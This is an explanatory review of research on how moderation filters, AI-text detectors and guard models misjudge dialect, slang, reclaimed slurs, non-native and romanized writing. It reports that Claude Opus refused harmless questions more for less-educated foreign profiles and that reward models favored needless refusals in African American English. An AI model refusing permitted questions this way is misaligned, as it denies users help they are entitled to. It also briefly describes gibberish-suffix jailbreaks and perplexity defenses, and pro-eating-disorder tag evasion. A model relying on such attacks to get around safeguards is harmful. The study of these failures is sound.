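Altered spelling can also accompany serious harm. In 2012 Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and the communities that used them began respelling them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) covers 2.4 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 that contained any of 17 original hashtags or 672 variants. Over time the variants became more common and less like the originals.

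Twitter had no such ban, so it gives some idea of what people would have written without one. Variants appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but in 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 tweets. After the ban, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. The two sites had somewhat different users, but the timing makes the ban a likely cause.

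The 51.9% overstates how many people were disguising their tags, because the researchers counted any closely related tag as a variant. Their list included "bulimic" and the plural "eatingdisorders", which are ordinary words. More heavily altered tags are stronger evidence of disguise. Variants that differed from the original by four characters appeared in about 10% of the Instagram posts, whereas only 23 of the 4,043 tweets had a variant that differed by more than one character.

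Even here, evasion may not have been the only motive. Newcomers used the most heavily altered tags, and people tended to return to standard spellings the longer they stayed. Posts with more heavily altered tags also received slightly more likes. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have used extreme spellings to show that they belonged. But they note that some apparent newcomers could have been banned users with new accounts, who would have had good reason to disguise their tags more. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

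The posts with altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). In this community, an altered tag was therefore some evidence of risk, but much weaker evidence of malice, since many of the people posting were probably ill themselves. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers, suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to organizations that could help. That would reach people at risk whether they had respelled a tag to evade the ban or to fit in.

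Because platforms have banned altered spellings too, some people have switched to words that don't need respelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes how pro-eating disorder communities adopt innocent tags, including one also used for 3D modeling, because platforms can't block them without blocking harmless posts. In its example, every word is spelled correctly, and the video combines such a tag with a picture of an empty bowl, a song about wanting a perfect body and the word "breakfast".

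## Are dialect speakers and in-group speech wrongly flagged more often?

Most research on this question concerns African American English (AAE) on Twitter and follows two papers from 2019. One of them, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), compared Perspective API's toxicity scores for AAE phrases and their general American equivalents. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

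To measure how often this happens, Sap and colleagues used two public collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for abuse, one from 2017 with about 25,000 tweets and one from 2018 with about 100,000. They trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets left out of its training. Of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the 2017 classifier called 46.3% offensive, compared with 9.0% for "white-aligned" tweets, meaning tweets in language typical of white Americans. The 2018 classifier wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. It also labeled 30.5% of the abusive, hateful or spam tweets in the white-aligned group as normal, but only 4.2% of those in AAE.

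Ordinary users probably wouldn't face error rates this high. The 2017 collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from an online hate speech database, and annotators called 77% of the tweets offensive, so a harmless tweet there is likely to contain a word that was offensive in many of the others.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets not selected for abuse. On average, the 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. These tweets were unlabeled, so the gap is evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally offensive in both dialects, which the researchers say they assumed.

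Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five datasets and compared how they labeled 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English (AAE) and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. For all five datasets, the classifier gave at least one negative label more often to AAE tweets. The only significant exception was a "racism" label that one classifier gave to 0.3% of white-aligned tweets and 0.1% of AAE tweets.

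### Whose tweets count as AAE?

Twitter doesn't record its users' dialect or race, so both teams relied on the statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, which learned the vocabulary of different groups by matching the locations of tweets to census data on who lived there. Because the model relies on vocabulary, it selects the tweets with the most visible features of the dialect and can miss people who switch between African American English and standard English.

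This probably makes the gap look larger than it is for Black users in general. Sap and colleagues also tested tweets from 374 Black and 3,184 white users who had stated their race in a survey. The 2017 classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for the Black users and 13.5% for the white users. The ratio between these groups was about 1.5, compared with about 2.1 between the two dialects.

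Perspective's scores were also much less correlated with dialect in ordinary tweets. The correlation between AAE and toxicity was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labeled collections (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. However, most tweets get low scores whoever writes them, so a weak correlation could hide a larger gap among the few that score high enough for a filter to act.

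### From annotator to label to model

Bias can enter when researchers collect tweets, before anyone labels them. Researchers often search for words that appear in abuse, and some of those words are common in harmless AAE. Annotators then see a tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom, and many label it offensive because it contains such a word. A classifier trained on their labels learns to associate the word, and perhaps other features of AAE, with abuse. In the 2018 collection, the words that counted most toward "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word spelled with an "-a", which many Black people use among themselves as a friendly or neutral term.

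Annotators' own views affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would learn to over-flag AAE and miss anti-Black language. Choosing annotators for their expertise may not be enough to prevent this. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the collections that Davidson and colleagues used, and a classifier trained on it still flagged AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

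Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge AAE differently if they knew what it was. They had five people rate each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions. Some annotators saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some saw the author's likely race. These are the results for AAE tweets:

| What annotators saw | Could offend someone | Offensive to the annotator |
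|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly changed whether they were offended themselves.

The instructions may explain part of the effect. Annotators in both informed groups were told that the n-word with an "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The annotators, about three quarters of whom were white, may have just applied this rule, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. A company that wants better labels might not care why the instructions work, but it would need to know each writer's dialect or race, which software can guess wrong.

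### Profanity, grammar or spelling?

Some of the gap comes from unequal use of particular words. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues compared, the n-word with an "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The figures for "b\*tch" were 1.7% and 0.5%. They therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. The table shows how often classifiers trained on the 2017 and 2018 collections gave each label, with AAE first and white-aligned English second:

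| Collection and label | All tweets | With the n-word ("-a") | With "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, hate speech | 4.9% / 1.9% | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| 2017, offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| 2018, hate speech | 11.1% / 6.1% | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |
| 2018, abusive | 17.8% / 8.0% | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |

Once a tweet contained the n-word, both classifiers gave it one of the two negative labels more than 99% of the time, whichever group it came from. For these tweets, nearly all of the inequality comes from how often each group uses the word. But among tweets containing "b\*tch", the 2018 classifier was still 2.7 times as likely to label AAE tweets as hate speech. The AAE tweets may have contained other offensive words more often, or the classifier may have reacted to harmless features of the dialect.

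Sap and colleagues made a similar check by leaving out every tweet with a given word. Without tweets containing the n-word spelled with an "-a", the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the 2018 collection fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38, so this second correlation doesn't depend on that spelling.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rule. A children's game that forbids all swearing can correctly flag a friendly "b\*tch", but a hate speech filter would be wrong to do so. The filter has even less reason to flag a Black user who greets a friend with the n-word. Davidson and colleagues point out that people generally treat the "-er" form as a racist slur, while the "-a" form reflects AAE pronunciation and is usually harmless when African Americans use it. Software that changed "-a" to the dictionary spelling, "-er",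 could turn a greeting into a slur.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested profanity more directly. They began with 50,000 tweets that were very likely in AAE, found about 6,000 with swear words they could replace, and substituted milder words such as "butt" for "ass" and "people" for "bitches". They then ran classifiers trained on the same 2017 and 2018 collections on both versions:

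| Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (2017) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (2018) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (2018) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Profanity clearly matters, but most of the reworded tweets still got a negative label. For example, the 2017 classifier still called a tweet beginning "Ya friend telling all ya business to ya man" offensive. Some of the remaining flags may be due to incomplete rewording. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Nobody had labeled the reworded tweets, so some may also have been real insults. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that removing swear words reduces flags, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on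 which replacements they chose.

AAE grammar seemed to make little difference to how often tweets were labeled offensive. The 2017 classifier labeled 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets offensive, and the rates for tweets with four kinds of AAE grammar were between 25.4% and 28.7%. The rate was 27.9% for tweets with forms such as "he be", which describes something that happens regularly. But all of the tweets were probably in AAE, so the comparison can't show whether the classifier would have been less likely to label the same sentence offensive in standard grammar.

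Grammar may matter more in language models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how strongly six models favored standard English when continuing AAE text. Grammar had the largest effect, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". But the experiment measured how models continue a text, and a model that "corrects" a double negative won't necessarily flag it. Harris and colleagues had only 138 tweets in the category that included double negatives, too few for a firm conclusion.

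The best hint about spelling comes from Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. They compared "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you", which contains no profanity:

| System | "I can't forget you" | "Cant fuhgit you" |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Detoxify, an open-source classifier | 0.03 | 0.76 |
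| Detoxify's "unbiased" version | 0.02 | 0.53 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both versions of Detoxify would flag the respelled message, but Perspective wouldn't. This is one pair of sentences, and the second also lacks an "I" and an apostrophe, so it shows only that a harmless respelling can raise a score a lot.

Resende and colleagues also analyzed tweets, YouTube captions and two sets of interviews. Messages with more AAE expressions tended to get worse scores from most systems, even after they controlled for grammar, types of vocabulary and meaning. The effect was weaker in the interviews. The researchers counted the expressions with a dictionary of Black American speech, so the result is mainly about vocabulary. None of these studies isolates spelling on a large scale.

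In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that one widely used classifier scored African American English text 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. That average doesn't show how many harmless messages a filter would block. Ghimire argues that the more worrying harm comes from the threshold for blocking, which seems neutral but turns a difference in scores into a difference in who gets blocked.

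### Reward models and chatbots

Dialect can also affect chatbot training. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give answers people would prefer. If the reward model scores answers to AAE users badly, the chatbot may learn to refuse the wrong requests.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and checked whether each model still gave the better answer a higher score. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

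The models wrongly favored refusals in some cases and harmful answers in others. Given a standard English prompt about where to euthanize a sick dog, one model favored a supportive answer that suggested talking to a vet, but it favored a refusal when the answers were in AAE. Another model correctly favored refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN, but when the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favored an answer that gave the number.

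Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that the models gave to the same text in each dialect. All 17 scored standard English higher than AAE produced by conversion software. On 2,365 pairs that included AAE written or spoken by people, nine scored the AAE significantly higher, six scored standard English higher and two showed no clear difference. The conversion, as well as the dialect, may therefore have lowered the scores of the converted text, since AAE-speaking students had rated part of the software's output as only moderately natural. But the human texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't usually score. The evidence that these models are less accurate on AAE is stronger than the evidence that they penalize it.

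One likely cause is a lack of AAE in training data, which filters can make worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove AAE from training collections. AAE makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. False positives may therefore leave future models with fewer examples of harmless AAE.

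Telling a language model which dialect it is judging may not help the way it helped human annotators. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets that expressed the same thing in AAE and standard English. The models rated the AAE versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap grew when the models saw both versions together, and also when the dialects were named. The study tested trait ratings, not safety decisions, and its models, which included GPT-4o mini, were far from the best available in 2026. Still, a developer planning to give a guard model a dialect label should test whether the label makes its decisions worse.

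### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, such as the n-word among Black people. The usual way to fix bad labels is to ask members of the group, but members may disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Each annotated 100 tweets containing a slur that their community had reclaimed: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) or the b-word.

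The researchers measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. No question scored above 0.33 for any of the three words. Agreement was only 0.17 to 0.20 on whether a filter should report a tweet by a member of the annotator's own group. In interviews, people linked their judgments to their upbringing and personal experience with the word. The tweets also lacked context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to one tweet because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other found it nonsensical.

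This disagreement among annotators makes it hard to say exactly how many reclaimed slurs a filter flags wrongly. The researchers recruited the annotators through organizations for people who work in AI, so the sample was not representative. Agreement scores can also be low when almost everyone gives the same answer, so they may overstate the disagreement on some questions. But a platform that asked six other people might well get different "correct" labels.

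Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who wanted a tweet reported with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators assumed that the author was Black, but only 0.14 when they assumed that the author was not. Every tweet with the word scored at least 0.40. For the f-word, the difference was almost the same whether or not annotators assumed an in-group author, and for the b-word it was slightly smaller when they did. These comparisons treat Perspective's scores as probabilities, which they may not be for real tweets. Still, they suggest that Perspective scores the n-word roughly as people would if an outsider had written it. Perspective also gave a high score to a tweet about smoking 20 "f\*gs", a British word for cigarettes.

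Research on LGBTQIA+ speech has found similar problems. Dorn and others, whose work Chance and colleagues built on, found that models often flagged harmless uses of slurs by gender-queer speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also describes a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. A score that depends heavily on rude words will rate drag queens' mock insults as more toxic than a white nationalist's polite posts.

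### Filters that companies actually use

Most of these experiments used classifiers that researchers had trained themselves, and social media companies rarely reveal enough about their own filters to show whether those behave the same way. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, a filter that the streaming site Twitch provides for live chats. They set up streams that only they could see and sent more than 107,000 messages from four research collections, with the filters for discrimination at their strictest setting.

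AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones. The 16% is partly due to test messages that people wrote to fool classifiers. In a collection of real online comments, AutoMod blocked about 9% of the harmless messages.

AutoMod did far worse when harmless messages contained sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow such words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering or affectionate way. Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering messages around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. It also held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a message whose writer found trans students gross and so wanted separate classes for them.

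When the researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups, AutoMod blocked all 110. This would put people who use reclaimed slurs at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. But the audit didn't compare AAE with standard English, so it can't show whether AutoMod flags Black users more often than white users. It also can't show how AutoMod treats dialects of other languages, such as Arabic, because all of its messages were in English.

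Shukla and colleagues describe a separate 2025 audit, by Hartmann and others, that found this problem beyond Twitch, in moderation services that companies offer to developers. Most of the services flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate, and they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to decide what to flag.

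## What is known about wrongly flagged young people and non-native writers?

Much less direct evidence exists on young people and non-native writers than on speakers of African American English (AAE), for whom several studies have measured how often classifiers flag harmless tweets. The best-documented mistakes affecting non-native writers come from software that looks for AI-written text, not threats. Most of the research on young people measures what filters miss.

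### Perplexity

Some of the software that might misjudge non-native writers relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity averages the probabilities of the tokens that actually followed, on a logarithmic scale:

log(perplexity) = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

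Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Suppose this is true of the six words in "I need to see a doctor", and someone types "doctro" instead of "doctor". The tokenizer splits the typo into "doct" and "ro". If the model gave "doct" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "ro" 1 in 10 (both numbers are invented), the perplexity of the sentence would rise to about 19.

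Detectors of AI-written text treat low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as suspicious because language models tend to choose probable words. Some filters for chatbot prompts look for high perplexity instead, because certain attacks add a string of gibberish to a request. Both could wrongly flag a language learner's writing, since a small vocabulary makes text more predictable while spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so.

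### Essays that look machine-written

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Humans wrote all of the essays, but on average the detectors labeled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors mislabeled the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity (more predictable wording, as measured by a language model) than the other TOEFL essays.

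The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the essays. When it gave the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to 12%, even though an AI had now edited them. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the share rose to 57%. Word choice clearly affects whether an essay is flagged, but the original comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of writing in a second language, because the two groups also differed in age and wrote for different purposes.

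People who did use AI could easily evade the detectors. The detectors flagged up to 100% of 31 college admission essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in more literary language.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays and on essays in Czech. These are the shares that each test wrongly flagged:

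| Test | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, English (2023) | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Plagramme, same English essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme, Czech essays | 2% | 1% |
| Plagramme, advanced Czech essays | 0% | 3.5% |

The gap in English was smaller than in 2023 but still large. Perplexity doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with how predictable the English essays were. In Czech, each difference was a single essay. Non-native writers' Czech was less predictable than that of native schoolchildren, the reverse of the English result. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Czech grammar gives learners more chances to make mistakes, and that these mistakes affect predictability more than a small vocabulary does.

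A gap between groups can be misleading. One of the researchers' own detectors wrongly flagged 48% of the non-native Czech essays and 28% of those by native schoolchildren. But the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary ones, the detector flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays.

Error rates may also differ in languages with non-Latin scripts. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that two widely studied detectors largely fail in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Greek, and attributes this to tokenizers that split words in these languages into more pieces.

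A false positive from an AI-text detector can lead to an accusation of cheating, and it can also matter in court. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists high false positive rates for non-native English writers among the reasons to doubt such detectors as legal evidence. But wrongly flagging a student's writing as AI-generated doesn't show that a safety filter would wrongly flag the student as a threat.

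### Prompts that look like attacks

Perplexity filters for prompts are more relevant to this question. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two versions against attacks that add a nonsensical string to a harmful request so that the chatbot will comply. One version scores the whole prompt. The other scores it in windows of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any window is too surprising. The researchers set the thresholds at the highest values in a collection of harmful requests without such strings, so both filters passed all of those requests by design. Both filters caught nearly all of the attacks.

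Jain and colleagues also ran the filters on ordinary, harmless instructions, using five language models to calculate perplexity. The whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of the instructions, ranging from 3% to 11% depending on the model. The windowed filter wrongly flagged an average of 8.9%, ranging from 2% to 16%.

These figures aren't broken down by writer or by spelling. Jain and colleagues note that grammar mistakes raise perplexity, so a filter would probably flag a learner's prompts more often than a fluent writer's. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns of false positives for code, web addresses and math, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds jargon and multilingual text. Romanized Hindi would probably have high perplexity under many models too, because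 its words can be spelled in many ways. A windowed filter might flag a long English message because of one romanized phrase. But no published test seems to have measured how often a perplexity filter flags misspelled or romanized prompts.

Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting about one in ten harmless prompts would be untenable. They suggest passing high-perplexity prompts to other defenses, or using the filter as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users. Identifying users this way could be especially unfair to language learners, who make mistakes in message after message and so would be flagged repeatedly.

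### What a chatbot knows about the user

A chatbot might also refuse a harmless question because of information about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short profiles of invented users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They counted how often GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 didn't choose an answer.

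Refusals rose clearly in only one of the models, Claude Opus, and for only one type of user:

| Profile | Questions Claude Opus refused |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| American, highly educated | 3.3% |
| American, less educated | 3.0% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.8% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% |

With no user profile, Claude Opus correctly answered a question about bombs that release much of their energy as heat. When the profile described the user as a Russian villager with little schooling, it said that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. The model also sometimes declined for reasons unrelated to safety, because a question seemed too technical for someone with the user's background.

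This experiment tested the effect of a stated profile, not of the user's own writing, since the questions were always in the same standard English. However, the main non-native profiles were in imitation broken English, such as "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", so their wording may also have affected the results. In a separate test, stated education had a large effect even though the profiles' wording barely changed. Claude Opus answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a more educated Iranian user and 69.3% for a less educated one, counting refusals as failures.

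All three models are more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. The risk is still worth testing for, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could build a similar profile of a real user.

### Young people's messages

The essay studies are somewhat reassuring about young writers, since most of the native writers in them were schoolchildren. Plagramme flagged none of the American eighth-graders' essays and 1% of the Czech schoolchildren's. But these results may not apply to group chats full of slang, which have little in common with school essays.

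Research on how young people talk online has focused more on harm that adults overlook. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21 to contribute hurtful messages they had received and to label others from public datasets. The researchers kept messages that participants found toxic but adults had considered harmless. One was "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", which contains no rude words but implies that the recipient is lazy.

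Automated systems also had trouble with these messages. In a test that mixed them with harmless ones, Perspective classified only 44% correctly, which is worse than random guessing. GPT-4o classified 61% correctly and did somewhat better when the prompt included details such as the young person's age and who sent the message. The sender matters because participants were more tolerant of remarks from friends than from strangers.

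GPT-4o also flagged some jokes, opinions and venting that both the participants and adults considered harmless. One was "Great, been crawling around in the shadows for a long time". These examples show what kinds of messages can be wrongly flagged, but they don't provide a false positive rate for young people's writing.

The study also provides limited evidence about false positives because the researchers looked for messages that adults had passed and young people found hurtful. They left out messages that adults found hurtful and young people did not. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Marwick and Boyd, which found that young people often see "drama" where adults see bullying. A filter trained on adults' labels would probably flag such messages, and this collection could not be used to detect the mistake.

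### Catching more risks by flagging more safe chats

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, tested safety software on 2,921 short exchanges between young people and chatbots, of which 1,852 were risky and 1,069 were safe. About a quarter came from real chats, and language models wrote the rest. The paper reports each system's precision and the share of risky exchanges it caught, which together imply the false positive rates in the last column:

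| System | Risky exchanges caught | Safe exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 1% |
| Perspective | 23% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 6% |
| Aegis | 45% | 12% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 21% |

All of the existing systems missed most of the risky exchanges. YouthSafe, a guard model that the researchers trained, caught far more of them but also flagged about one in five safe exchanges. Risky exchanges are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, and made up only 23% of exchanges in the real chats that 15 young volunteers shared with the researchers. If YouthSafe made mistakes at the same rates on those chats, about 56% of the exchanges it flagged would be risky, compared with 88% in the test.

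The test didn't vary slang or spelling, so we can learn little from these numbers about how either affects flagging. A flag doesn't necessarily mean the young person did something wrong, because many of the risks involve the chatbot's behavior, such as giving bad advice or making sexual remarks.

### Coded language that does refer to harm

Some of the coded language that teenagers see online is dangerous. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 1,755 harmful videos featuring or targeting teenagers on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. About 11% hid their meaning behind euphemism, irony or a positive description, such as "dimple art" for self-harm. Distractions such as irrelevant slogans, lots of emoji or visual effects appeared in 23%. Videos that used these tactics were more likely to still be on the platform after a month. A moderator who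 assumed that every unfamiliar phrase was innocent slang would miss some serious harm.

But a moderator who sees an unfamiliar phrase needs to know how often such phrases indicate harm, and these figures show only how often harmful videos contain coded language. The researchers labeled 1,755 harmless videos too, but they reported the tactics only for the harmful ones. If 11% of the harmless videos also used irony or euphemism, finding either would not help a moderator identify harmful videos. The study also doesn't show that teenagers came up with the coded words, since adults may have made many of the videos.

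Even ordinary words can be hard to judge. Zhou and colleagues think compliments such as "so cute!" under sexualized videos of minors are probably often grooming. Some may be, but others could come from classmates, and it's impossible to tell from the words alone who wrote them.

### The missing experiments

For non-native writers, the most useful experiment would start with harmless messages that language learners had sent to chatbots. Editors would correct the spelling and grammar without changing the meaning, and researchers would run both versions through the same guard models, perplexity filters and chatbots. If the systems flagged or refused the originals more often, the learners' errors would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to report results by proficiency, because a beginner's errors and an advanced learner's careful, simple prose could affect perplexity in opposite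 ways.

For young people, researchers could collect harmless messages in current slang and ask people of the same age to explain them and rewrite them in plain language. Comparing how often filters flag each version would separate the effect of the slang from that of the subject. Adults shouldn't be the only ones to decide which messages are harmless, because they may often misread them. A platform with many young users, such as Roblox, would be well placed to run this test.

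The test should also include messages in which children mention that someone is hurting them, because a filter that blocked such a message would make things worse for the child. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined the categories in 17 safety systems, policies and benchmarks and found none for these disclosures. None of the Arabic safety benchmarks they reviewed tests for disclosures of abuse by children writing in dialect, a mix of Arabic and English, or Arabizi. They also warn that a classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would flag thousands of ordinary complaints such as "my dad yelled at me", so the test would need many of those too.

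## Are these same writers also less protected?

A filter that misclassifies someone's writing can also fail to detect harm in it. If a bully threatens a classmate in romanized Bangla, which is how both normally write, and the filter doesn't detect the threat, the classmate will see it. Similarly, a chatbot might give an ordinary answer, with no mention of a helpline, to someone who writes in romanized Bangla that they want to die.

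*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how filters trained mainly on standard English both miss local forms of harm and flag harmless local slang. But filters also miss plenty of harm in standard English. To find out whether unfamiliar writing makes them miss more, researchers need to compare the same messages in standard and nonstandard forms.

### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

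*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 unsafe and 698 safe. The unsafe ones ranged from insults to requests for dangerous help. Each prompt appeared in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in a code-mixed version that replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Six language models labeled every version as safe, offensive, harmful or severe, and three guard models labeled each one as safe or unsafe.

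On average, the six language models passed 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in the code-mixed version and 63.4% in Latin letters. Romanization affected the guard models in different ways:

| System | Unsafe prompts passed, Bangla script | Unsafe prompts passed, romanized | Safe prompts flagged, Bangla script | Safe prompts flagged, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models (average) | 47.0% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
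| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |

Two of the guard models missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer in Latin letters, but it wrongly flagged almost one in five safe prompts, compared with one in a hundred in Bangla script. A Bangla speaker who writes in Latin letters could therefore be less protected by one guard and more often blocked by another.

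The increase in misses is better established than the 47.0% starting point. Kabir and colleagues gave the language models the names of the four labels but no definitions, and took the correct labels from the categories in older datasets. Some of the misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as unsafe. Such disagreements can't easily explain the increase, because the prompts were the same in every form.

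A translation model produced the romanized text, however, and nobody checked it by hand. People spell romanized words in several ways and shorten them, so their messages could be harder for a model to read than the machine's. The machine may also have introduced errors that people wouldn't make. The translation model was based on Google's Gemma, which might partly explain why Gemma 4 was the least affected of the six language models (its misses rose from 47.4% to 49.1%). Cohere's Command A+ was the most affected, with misses rising from 49.2% to 87.8%.

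The low false-positive rate offers limited reassurance because 576 of the 698 safe prompts were product complaints that the researchers had used templates to turn into customer-service questions. One says that a product isn't durable and asks how to get help from the seller. A model can correctly allow nearly all such prompts and still flag harmless jokes, slang or swearing.

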